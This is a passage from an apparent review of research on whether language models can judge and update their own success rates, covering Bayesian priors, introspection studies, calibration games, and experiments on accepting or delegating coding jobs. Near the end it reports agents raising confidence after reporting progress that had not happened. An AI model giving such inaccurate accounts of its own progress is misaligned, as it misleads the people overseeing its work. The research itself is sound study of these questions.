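"Roughly the amount the results warrant" needs a yardstick, and Bayesian statistics supplies one. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that before the test an agent expects to pass 80% of repair jobs, and that its uncertainty about its success rate follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. This amounts to treating its earlier experience as ten imaginary attempts, eight of them successful. It then passes 5 of 20 real attempts. Adding the two sets together gives

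new estimate = (8 + 5) ÷ (10 + 20) = 13/30, or about 43%

The results warranted a fall of about 37 points. If the agent now reports 75%, it has moved by 5 points, which is about 14% of the warranted revision:

share of warranted revision = (0.80 − 0.75) ÷ (0.80 − 0.433) ≈ 0.14

A share of 1 is a full response, zero is no response, and anything above 1 is an overreaction. A negative share means the estimate moved the wrong way.

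But the same 75% could come from a much more reasonable agent. If the starting distribution is Beta(80, 20), the average is still 80%, but it is based on the equivalent of 100 earlier attempts. After the same test, the estimate should be 85/120, or about 71%, so an agent that reports 75% has made more than half of the warranted revision. A tester can't tell whether a small revision is stubborn or rational without knowing how firmly the agent held its first estimate.

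A fair test therefore has to establish how firm the agent's estimate is before the agent sees any results. Otherwise, the agent could claim a firm prior to excuse not changing its estimate. One way is to ask for a range, which should be wider for a weaker prior, since the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points for Beta(8, 2) and about 4 for Beta(80, 20). Another is to ask what the agent would estimate after ten failures in a row, which should be 40% for Beta(8, 2) and 73% for Beta(80, 20). If the two answers imply very different priors, the agent may not have a stable one to measure.

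More evidence also helps to distinguish an agent with a strong prior from a stubborn one. An agent with the Beta(80, 20) prior that passes 50 of 200 attempts should estimate 43%, the same as the less certain agent after 20 attempts. If it still reports 75%, its strong prior no longer explains the estimate. The same calculation can include a predecessor's scores by discounting them. If the predecessor's 20 attempts are worth only five of the model's own, an agent with the Beta(8, 2) prior should lower its estimate to about 62%.

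All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that the next job resembles those in the test. Bayesian theory adds another complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites a 1982 result by Dawid about a forecaster who gives a probability for one event after another. It would be incoherent for the forecaster to revise these forecasts because of a finite record, however badly calibrated the record suggests the forecaster is. Representing the forecaster's reliability as a separate uncertain quantity avoids this problem. The Beta distribution in the example does this by describing uncertainty about the agent's success rate. Roush's *Second Guessing* develops a general framework of this kind, including a principled way to decide when to stop doubting oneself.

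### When other evidence could outweigh the results

A model might have evidence about its abilities that its test results leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a similar problem for people. A pilot calculates in flight that there is enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the planned one, then notices that the plane is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their realising it. The calculation may be sound, but the pilot now has a reason to distrust it.

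Philosophers disagree about what the pilot should believe. "Steadfast" responses keep the original conclusion, "conciliatory" ones give it up, and on the "total evidence" view the answer depends on how strong the evidence is on each side. The altitude gives only the pilot a reason to doubt the calculation. Someone on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings could still trust it. Similarly, one model's poor score on repair jobs does not discredit a different model that proposes the same patch.

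The philosopher David Christensen argues that the pilot has to set the calculation aside while deciding whether to trust it. This matters for an agent with a 25% success rate that sees an obvious fix for a bug and decides that its record doesn't apply. It may well have seen an obvious fix in many of the jobs it failed. To settle the matter without relying on the judgement in doubt, the pilot could use a device that measures blood oxygen, and the agent could run the program's tests.

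An internal signal could also help if it had separated successes from failures in the past. In another invented example, an agent passes 25% of jobs, and an internal sign of familiarity is present in 80% of the jobs it will pass and 20% of those it will fail. When the sign is present, the chance of success rises to 57%. The sign adds to the agent's record but doesn't replace it, and only graded results can show how well it predicts success.

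### The dispute over privileged access

Some researchers think models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people know they feel without observing their own behaviour.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. They give the example of a model that says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" after a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication. The statement is probably not introspective, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the feedback. By this definition, a self-assessment based only on evaluation results involves no introspection, however closely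 it follows the results.

Binder and colleagues tested for introspection by asking models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether a number would be even. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as a dummy predictor. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same behaviour for comparison. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. Training on more examples did not close the gap.

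In another experiment relevant to the predecessor case, the team changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself. They trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that it was doing more than repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

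Binder and colleagues suggest that the models internally work out their answer and then report the property they were asked about. That would explain why they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It also limits what the result implies about ability, because a model could predict its answer perfectly without knowing whether the answer is right, and a repair job takes many more steps than a film review. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when the question was closer to reliability and asked whether hints or a user asking "Are you sure?" would sway a model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

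Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a different explanation of the main result. Every model resembles itself more than any other model, so it could predict itself best without any special access. They compared 21 open models, some differing only in the random numbers that started their training. For each pair, they checked how well one model's answers to questions about grammar and likely next words matched the probabilities the other assigned to the text. The match depended on how similar the two models were, and pairing a model with itself gave no extra benefit. However, these models had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models had also shown little ability to do so without that training.

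Critics have also proposed stricter definitions of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same or less computation. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judged that of other models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a model must represent its internal states *as* its own. They accept that Binder's models may have privileged access, but argue that simulating an answer does not meet this further condition. Privileged access is enough for judging ability, because an internal signal that predicted failure would be useful whether or not the model represented it as its own.

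*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that models can have privileged access without special training. On average, the models tested predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming a particular word in a coming reply. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks with no established right answer, so the result doesn't show that a model can predict when it will succeed.

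Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same record of Llama's results, predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. The training record mattered more than which model made the predictions. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour.

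*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows why such comparisons can miss a real signal. The three models' outcomes matched on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe reading one model's activations could predict another model's success fairly well. The researchers therefore scored the trained probes, unchanged, only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On these questions, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% over the other model's for factual recall, but no advantage for mathematics. This is probably because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while any competent model can detect how difficult a mathematics problem is.

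Defenders of privileged access would need to show that a model's stated predictions of its own success are more accurate than those of a near-identical model with the same record and computing budget. The comparison should focus on tasks where the two models' outcomes differ. Ashuach's probes do not show this, because a signal in a model's activations may not affect its answer. Sceptics would need to train the models to report whatever signal they have and still find no advantage on those same tasks, rather than just a tie over a whole test set.

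Current evidence gives models little reason to trust their own estimates over a well-run test. Their one remaining advantage in judging themselves is small, limited to factual recall, and concerns which questions they will get right. It could help a model choose between two tasks, but it hardly justifies giving the model's prior estimate of its overall success rate as much weight as 100 attempts.

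### What an experiment has to vary

To show that a model responds to its results, an experiment has to vary four things:

- **The content of the results.** The same model should see 5 passes in one run and 15 in another, after stating its first estimate and how firmly it holds it.
- **Their truth.** Some of the results should be false, and the model should have a way to find out which, such as a log or a test it can run.
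- **Their source.** The same figures should come from a reliable tester, from an unreliable one, and from a report on a predecessor.
- **The task predicted afterwards.** The model should predict its success on new jobs of the same kind, where its estimates ought to move, and on unrelated jobs, where they should barely change.

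## When a model is given its scores or a record of its results

A prompt can give a model its results as finished scores, such as 62% in law, or as a log of past questions with each answer marked right or wrong. The model only has to copy a finished score, but it has to work out the score from a log.

### Copying finished scores

Yin and colleagues designed LADDER to compare these cases. They took 500 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams, with 25 from each of 20 subjects. Each of their 18 models worked through 50 sessions of 50 questions, answering each question and stating its confidence. Another language model played the user and replied to each answer in a sentence or two.

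These simulated users were unreliable by design. Each was an expert in three subjects, where it was told to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it was told to accept right answers and either accept wrong ones or sound unsure. For example, when Qwen-Plus gave a wrong figure for how many Americans value a free press, the user thanked it and called the news reassuring.

The researchers then compared estimates of the model's accuracy in each subject, made with five levels of information:

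| Level | Information available | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A fixed 50% for every subject |
| 1 | Names of the subjects | The model |
| 2 | Log of questions and user replies | The model, or a statistical program |
| 3 | Verified result of every answer | A counting program |
| 4 | Finished accuracy for each subject | The model |

Fidelity at level 3 is always 1.000 because the program counts the same verified results that define the true accuracy. All 18 models also scored 1.000 at level 4, but the prompt required them to report the supplied accuracies exactly. They had to copy the figures, not use them.

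### Tallying a log

To test tallying by itself, Yin and colleagues replaced the users' replies with plain labels. They collected answers to 398 questions, 19 or 20 in each subject, and labelled each answer right or wrong. Three models read their logs and estimated their accuracy in each subject, and a program counted the same labels. The researchers also hid or flipped some of the labels. In each cell below, the first figure is the model's fidelity and the second is the counting program's:

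| Model | All labels correct | Half the labels missing | 15% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.989 / 1.000 | 0.940 / 0.962 | 0.844 / 0.846 | 0.715 / 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.927 / 0.945 | 0.858 / 0.876 | 0.760 / 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 / 1.000 | 0.885 / 0.913 | 0.884 / 0.902 | 0.886 / 0.874 |

With correct labels, the two stronger models were off by about one percentage point or less per subject. Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5 points, although its prompt contained all the information it needed. It would have done better, scoring 0.867, if it had given its overall accuracy for every subject.

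Flipped labels hurt the strong models most, and simple arithmetic explains why. If a model's true accuracy is a and 30% of its labels are flipped, the share of answers labelled right is on average

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

Random flips pull every score towards 50%, so they change a score less when it is already close to 50%. A model that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 68% of the time, which is 27 points too low, while one that is right 60% of the time appears to be right 54% of the time, only 6 points too low.

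GPT-5.5's fidelity was almost the same as the counting program's at both levels of noise, so it seems to have treated the labels as correct. It couldn't tell from the labels which ones were false, or how many. Someone who knew that 30% were flipped could subtract 0.3 from the observed rate and divide by 0.4, which turns 68% back into 95%. Even without knowing that, GPT-5.5 would probably have done better by giving some weight to its own first estimate, since it had scored 0.858 in the main test from the subject names alone.

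Oddly, Qwen2.5-7B's fidelity *rose* from 0.835 to 0.886 when 30% of its labels were wrong. Yin and colleagues conclude only that label noise and tallying errors don't necessarily add together. The two can cancel out. Qwen2.5-7B overrated itself by 25 points without a log, and if its tallies were also too high, labels that lowered its estimates would have brought them closer to the truth. This is a guess, because the researchers don't report the direction of its errors in this experiment.

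Chance may also have affected the result, since each condition used one fixed set of flipped labels. Across the ten combinations of noise and missing labels that the researchers tried, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.835 and 0.889, with no clear pattern. Label quality seems to have made little difference to the model's score, so the result is poor evidence that wrong feedback helps.

### Missing feedback and wrong feedback

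The logs from the main test were much messier, because verdicts had to be inferred from the user's replies. A rule-based program looked for clear approval or rejection in each reply. It found a verdict for only 5% to 16% of answers, depending on the model.

Yin and colleagues pooled each model's sessions and counted the verdicts that the program found, which gave an average fidelity of 0.852 across the 18 models. Correcting the wrong verdicts raised it to 0.886, and then adding verdicts for all the other answers raised it to 1.000. Missing feedback therefore lowered fidelity about three times as much as wrong feedback did.

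That comparison depends on how many verdicts were missing and how many were wrong. About seven in eight answers had no verdict, and most of the verdicts given were right. In the experiment with plain labels, removing half the labels lowered GPT-5.5's fidelity by about 5 points, while flipping 15% of them lowered it by about 14. A false label therefore does more harm than a missing one, at least when the missing labels are a random sample.

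In the main test, the program was more likely to miss verdicts on correct answers, because the simulated users often praised Qwen-Max with phrases its rules didn't recognise, such as "that was accurate". It found verdicts on 158 answers, and half of those answers were correct, although the model was right 79% of the time overall. A count based on those verdicts made Qwen-Max look much weaker than it was, and correcting the false verdicts couldn't fix that. A product that learned mostly from complaints would have the same problem.

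In a sample of replies, the original rules caught only about 22% of the clear verdicts, and an expanded set caught about 73%. Users had therefore given some of the "missing" feedback, but the original rules didn't recognise it.

The models read the replies directly, without these rules, but they did not do well either. Fifteen of the 18 gave a less accurate profile after reading the log than they had from the subject names alone. The accuracy of GLM-5's profile fell from 0.904 to 0.568. It had answered 96% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of that error must be underestimation. Perhaps it took the users' polite follow-up questions as signs of doubt. The three models that improved had all started with estimates at least 23 points too high or too low on average.

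For 12 of the 18 models, using a single average of the program's verdicts for every subject was also more accurate than the model's own reading of the log. The task was hard because a session had only two or three questions per subject, and the log kept only the first part of each question and reply. But a model in ordinary use would have a similar problem, since most users don't grade every answer.

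### Estimates made without any record

A model's estimate before it sees any results matters because the results have to correct its errors. Given only the subject names, 14 of the 18 models made estimates closer to their true accuracy than a fixed guess of 50%. The weaker models tended to overrate themselves, Mistral-7B by 20 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 25. Several strong recent models underrated themselves, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus by about 23 points each, GLM-5.1 by 37 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 68.

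This seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Barkan and Kaddour and their colleagues found on programming tasks. Differences in difficulty may explain the conflict, because confidence that barely changes looks too high on a hard test and too low on an easy one. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the simplest explanation is that the effect is a statistical artefact that arises because confidence is only loosely related to accuracy.

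Some of Yin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They asked eight frontier models to estimate their accuracy on ten categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions. The models' average estimates ranged only from 74% to 87%, while their scores ranged from 51% to 88%. GPT-5.4-mini estimated 77% and scored 51%, and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 78% and scored 88%. Hard coding tasks could produce overconfidence in the same way. If a model always estimates that it will fix about three-quarters of the bugs, its estimate will be far too high on a set where it fixes a third.

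But difficulty can't explain the largest underestimates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate for MMLU-Pro matched its score of 86%. On the easier MMLU questions, its estimates averaged about 25%, though it scored about 93%. One explanation from the first section is that a model might underrate itself because its training text describes weaker systems, but that should have lowered both estimates.

A more mundane explanation is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have written 0.25 for every subject, because blind guessing on questions with four options scores 25% and the prompt opened with a reminder that the model had no history or outcomes to go on. Yin and colleagues do not print its individual estimates, but the errors they report fit this reading. Across all sessions, its shape error was 0.056, the same as for a profile that gives every subject one number. This would also explain why it seemed to judge the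 differences between subjects about as well as GPT-5.5, since a flat profile has a small shape error when a model is strong in nearly every subject.

The models' confidence in individual answers is further evidence against difficulty as the explanation. On the same MMLU questions, the expected calibration error of that confidence was 0.047 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.022 for Claude Opus 4.7, so both models' average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. They underrated themselves only when they had to estimate their accuracy on whole subjects without seeing the questions.

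Recent models aren't overconfident on all coding tasks either. Yin and colleagues also recorded confidence on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on a test of whether a model calls the right software function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 79% of the Python problems with an average confidence of about 39%. On the function calls it scored 72% with a confidence of about 89%, so the difference in accuracy can't explain the difference of about 50 points in confidence. The researchers warn that some of these gaps may come from how they extracted confidence and scored the tasks. For instance, the function-call test checked only the function's name and required arguments.

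The wording of the question matters too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted models' ratings of their confidence, effort and ability into estimated success rates. On the standard tasks, a Claude model underestimated its success rate by about 3 points when rating its confidence, 8 when rating its ability and 17 when rating its effort. A GPT model overestimated its success rate by 11 points when rating its confidence but was almost exactly right when rating its ability. So difficulty probably explains part of the difference between these exam questions and hard programming, but changing the question can shift a model's self-assessment by as much or more.

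### Predicting results on new questions

An accurate summary of past results is useful only if later results resemble them. In Yin and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, a separate rate for each subject, based on four questions, usually predicted results on the next four no better than one overall rate did. All six set-ups used Qwen models that had 1.5 to 14 billion weights and could call tools while they worked.

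Predictions from the overall rate missed a subject's later accuracy by 17 to 24 points on average, and those from the separate rates missed by 17 to 31. Much of this error is luck. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 70%, its score on four questions has a standard deviation of about 23 points, so even a perfect estimate would often look wrong. The experiment therefore shows that four results per subject are too few for a useful profile, but it can't show whether a profile built from 50 or 100 would help.

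The finding was clearer when the researchers used models' results without tools to predict the same models' results with tools. In all six set-ups, the success rates for each subject without tools were worse predictors than the overall success rate with tools. For one Qwen3-4B model, the average error was 38 points instead of 24. Results from one harness can therefore be a poor guide to performance in another, even when the model and subjects are the same.

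### A record of past confidence

A log can also include the model's earlier confidence, so the model can check whether it tends to be overconfident. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a game for this purpose. According to *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, the original was created for the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 to train people to match their stated confidence to their success rates.

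In the version for language models, a model answers 50 questions with four options each and states its confidence c. The questions come from TruthfulQA, which draws on common misconceptions. The score is

30 × log₂(4c) if the answer is right

30 × log₂(4(1 − c) ÷ 3) if it is wrong

A confidence of 25%, which is correct for a blind guess, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 60 points, but a wrong one loses 187. A player gets the best average score by stating the true probability that the answer is right.

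After the game, the researchers pasted a record of all 50 rounds into the prompt for new questions. It included each answer, the stated confidence, the correct answer and the score. It also gave running averages and a plain verdict, such as "overconfident". They tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The averages were:

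| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The combined method cut the calibration error by 58%, but reasoning alone produced four-fifths of that improvement, partly by making the models better at the tasks. With the combined method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 13% to 82%, so confidence that had been far too high became nearly justified. The game record alone removed only 6% to 21% of each model's calibration error.

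The record had no consistent effect on discrimination, raising it slightly when the models answered directly and lowering it slightly when they reasoned first. This makes sense, because a record of overconfidence gives little information about which new answers are wrong.

Two other results suggest that the models were not using the evidence carefully. More evidence should justify a larger and more precise correction, but ten rounds worked about as well as 50, and 100 made Llama-3.1-8B's calibration worse on the academic questions. Fang and colleagues suggest that a few rounds are enough to reveal a stable habit and that a long log makes that habit harder to detect.

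They also tried a simpler scoring rule, which adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This rule doesn't reward honesty, although they describe it as doing so. If the true chance of being right is q, the average score is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), so a player who is more than 50% sure should always claim the maximum. Calibration was nearly as good with this flawed rule, so the models may have responded to the list of mistakes, or just to the word "overconfident", with the scores adding little.

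The researchers did not give a model a false record in any of their three follow-up experiments, so it is unclear whether a well-calibrated model would also have lowered its confidence if given a record that wrongly showed it to be overconfident.

### Acting on the scores

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a set of eight experiments on 16 models, includes the best-known experiment on whether models act on their scores. The first experiment used 5,000 questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations, to measure each model's strengths. Wang recorded confidence in five ways, such as letting a model bet points on an answer, skip a question or call a tool. Other experiments looked at feedback, transfer between domains and tasks that combine skills.

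Experiment 9 tested what models did with their results. It used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. A model could answer a part itself, use a tool or hand the part over. Wang classified a domain as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The main measure was the *confident failure rate*, the share of weak-domain parts that a model answered by itself and got wrong.

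There were four conditions. The first gave the model no scores, the second gave it its own scores, and the third added an instruction to use them. In the fourth, an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model could attempt. The failure rates cover all 16 models, and the other two columns cover 11 of them:

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts passed on | Parts solved, if all those passed on are solved |
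|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 0.600 | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Scores and instruction | 0.514 | 23.5% | 52.3% |
| Outside router | 0.143 | 54.3% | 75.3% |

Giving models their scores did not significantly change the failure rate, while the instruction reduced it modestly and the router reduced it by a large amount. Wang calls this a "knowing-doing gap" and concludes that developers should build external controls instead of trying to improve models' self-knowledge.

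The first part of that conclusion has better support than the second. Models with their scores passed on somewhat more work, so they didn't ignore the scores completely. A model that receives a task and a list of scores, but isn't told what the scores are for, may reasonably assume that it should attempt the task. The improvement after the instruction suggests that part of the problem was not knowing what the experimenter wanted. But even with the instruction, models failed on about half of the weak-domain parts.

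The router's failure rate is low largely because of how failure is defined. The router takes work in weak domains away from the model, and a part that the model never attempts can't count as its failure. The share of parts that the model solved by itself fell from 32.4% to 21.0%, and the model would not have failed about 39% of the parts that the router took away.

The benefit therefore depends on who takes over. The 75.3% in the table holds only if the helper is always right. In a separate set of 540 parts, the people and tools that took over were right only 50.2% of the time. Wang estimates that with helpers like these, the router would raise the share of solved parts from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller gain. This also means it can be sensible for a model to keep a difficult task. If a model is right 45% of the time in a weak domain and the helper is right 50% of the time, handing the task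 over gains five percentage points, which may not justify the cost of the help.

The paper has other weaknesses. Wang is an independent researcher and the only author, and tested only one proprietary frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 28% of the results for task parts in Experiment 9 are missing because calls to the models failed. When Wang counted missing results as wrong, the router's reduction in failures shrank from about 73% to 56%. Some figures are inconsistent. The headline reduction is 76% in most places but 62% in a table comparing MIRROR with earlier work. The text gives the highest failure rate without scores as 0.937, but a table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 1.000. The reference list also appears to give the wrong title and co-authors for the study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut. The order of the four conditions is plausible, but the exact values are not reliable enough to use.

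No one seems to have independently replicated Experiment 9. The closest later work is *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which tests whether newer models can decide when to delegate a job to a partner with a known record. In one scenario, the partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at one kind of job. Delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, and the backup option costs 3.5. The model then sees the partner succeed or fail at an unrelated kind of job. It should delegate in both cases, because the new result is irrelevant to the decision.

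GPT-5.6 Sol made the right choice in 962 of 972 decisions, or 99%. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 81%. Models can act sensibly on a record, at least when the costs make one option clearly better. But the record in these scenarios belongs to a partner, so the results don't show that these models would hand over a job because of their own poor record.

### What each step requires

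Suppose a log shows that an agent succeeded at five of its last 20 repair jobs, and a user offers the agent another. If the prompt already gives the 25% success rate, the agent can copy it. Otherwise, it has to count carefully and, if the log's verdicts on success are unreliable, have some idea of how often they are wrong. To predict the next result, it also needs information that the log may not contain, such as whether the new bug resembles the old ones and whether the harness has changed. To respond well to the offer, it needs to know how bad a failure would be and who else could do the work.

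Developers can do some of this work for the model. An ordinary program can count verified results exactly, so a prompt should contain the totals and the number of attempts as well as the raw log. The prompt can also state how much harm a failure would do and how reliable the alternative is. Predicting how the model will do on a new job is harder to hand to a program, because someone has to judge which past jobs are similar enough to use as evidence.

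## When a model sees its own successes and failures as it works

An agent at work usually sees its results one at a time, rather than as a final score or an organized log. Many of these results give only a hint of whether the whole task will succeed.

### A verdict after every job

The simplest form of this evidence is a clear verdict on each job. Barkan and colleagues gave models these verdicts in their second experiment, the paid-work game described earlier, in which a model accepts or declines jobs that could each earn or lose it $1. Each run offered nine programming jobs in a row, and the model's context window kept the full history, including its code, the verdicts and its running profit.

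The researchers wanted half of all offers to be jobs the model could do. They took 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and built one run for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable jobs. Each run had nine jobs, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible orders, so each model played 512 runs. The researchers replaced a few tasks for two models released later.

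On the ninth job, every model's average stated confidence was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's confidence had barely moved since the first job, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence fell somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell much further, to about half of offers by the fifth job. Its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

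The models that earned more had hardly improved at telling which jobs they could do. Their AUROC rose slightly at best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not rise at all. They earned more because they accepted fewer jobs. Since half the jobs were solvable,

average profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 97% of the solvable jobs and 83% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 7 cents per offer. If it raises its cut-off and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents, even though it ranks the jobs as before. Raising the cut-off helps only if the ranking already contains some information about which jobs are solvable, because declining jobs at random would reduce both shares by the same proportion and gain nothing.

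That ranking may have required little self-knowledge. All the original models solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so a model could rank these tasks well just by recognising which ones are hard for models in general.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from their failures. The instructions said that accepting a job and failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that the model should be more judicious in future. A model could follow that advice after a single failure without keeping count of its successes and failures. The 512 runs could help settle this, because some begin with several solvable jobs and others with several unsolvable ones. A model that learns from its results should be less confident after a bad start than after a good one. The published averages combine all the runs, so they don't show whether this happened.

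A model can also take its record into account and still be more than 50% confident. The agent in the earlier Bayesian example starts at 80% with a prior worth ten attempts. If it passes four of its first eight jobs, its estimate should fall to 12/18, or 67%. With a prior worth 100 attempts, it should fall only to 78%. The models also received verdicts only on jobs they accepted, so a cautious model had even less evidence. GPT-4.1's nearly constant confidence is harder to justify, but even that could be reasonable with a strong enough prior.

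### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues describe the models' decisions as approximately rational, meaning that each model acted as if it were using its stated probabilities to maximise the expected value of its money. Those probabilities were too high, so decisions that were reasonable given the model's estimates still lost money.

The argument starts from the cut-offs mentioned earlier. At its cut-off, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. Write w for its profit so far, c for the cut-off at that profit, and u for the value it places on each level of profit. Then

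c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If a model with no profit yet accepts only jobs where it estimates its chance of success at above 60%, setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Most became less so once they were more than $2 in debt, which loosely resembles how people are more willing to gamble when they are behind.

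Risk aversion explains how a modest drop in confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances. If most of a model's estimates are near 75% and its cut-off is 70%, lowering every estimate by ten points turns most acceptances into refusals. Risk aversion also protected the models from some of their overconfidence, because with the same inflated estimates and a cut-off of 50%, they would have accepted more bad jobs.

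The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds. Besides the consistent cut-offs, Barkan and colleagues offer a second finding, that the value function they calculated from those cut-offs always rose with profit. But the equation above can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − c) ÷ c) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

If one extra dollar has positive value, then so does every other dollar, for any cut-offs between 0 and 1. The second finding was therefore almost guaranteed, and only the consistency of the cut-offs is real evidence.

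A model that discounts its own estimates could also produce consistent cut-offs. It might state a 70% chance of success but treat the job as an even bet, because its past failures suggest that its estimates are too high. This would look like risk aversion. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, it learned more from its failures than its stated confidence suggests. Barkan and colleagues accept that a model's stated probability may differ from the confidence that guides its decisions.

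### Estimates in the middle of a long job

Agents on long jobs usually have to judge their progress without being told whether they are succeeding. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The model couldn't see the tests that decided success, so it could judge only from the output of its own commands.

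The researchers expected estimates to improve as models became familiar with a task. Instead, every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident on average, even though the researchers had told the models that the aim was to give accurate estimates and that success at the repair itself would not be judged. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models did pick up useful evidence early on. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so AUROC improved at first. Then confidence on the failing tasks caught up, and AUROC fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better than the others.

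Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift. They paused repair jobs at three points and had a second agent, running on the same model, read the work so far and estimate the chance of success:

| Model | True success rate | Estimate at 25% of the job | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
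| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

All three became less confident, and Claude ended up below its true success rate. This reduced overconfidence, but confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the job later succeeded. Claude's fell slightly more on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on failures. A developer who used Claude's falling confidence as a signal to stop a job would have abandoned good patches at least as readily as bad ones. Gemini was the exception, since its estimates became somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures.

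Several differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite drifts. Barkan's models rated a job they were still doing, while Kaddour's agents read another agent's unfinished work, with a prompt that suggested looking for signs of confusion. An unfinished repair may look unpromising to any reader. The experiments also used different models and tasks.

Clearer signals during a job tend to move a model's confidence in the right direction. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) covers agents that navigate and handle objects. All eight models generally lowered their confidence after an explicit error, such as an unreachable destination, and raised it when they first saw an object they needed. But they also raised it after reporting progress that had not happened, though by less than after real progress, so a mistaken progress report can inflate the next estimate.

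### Judging the finished work

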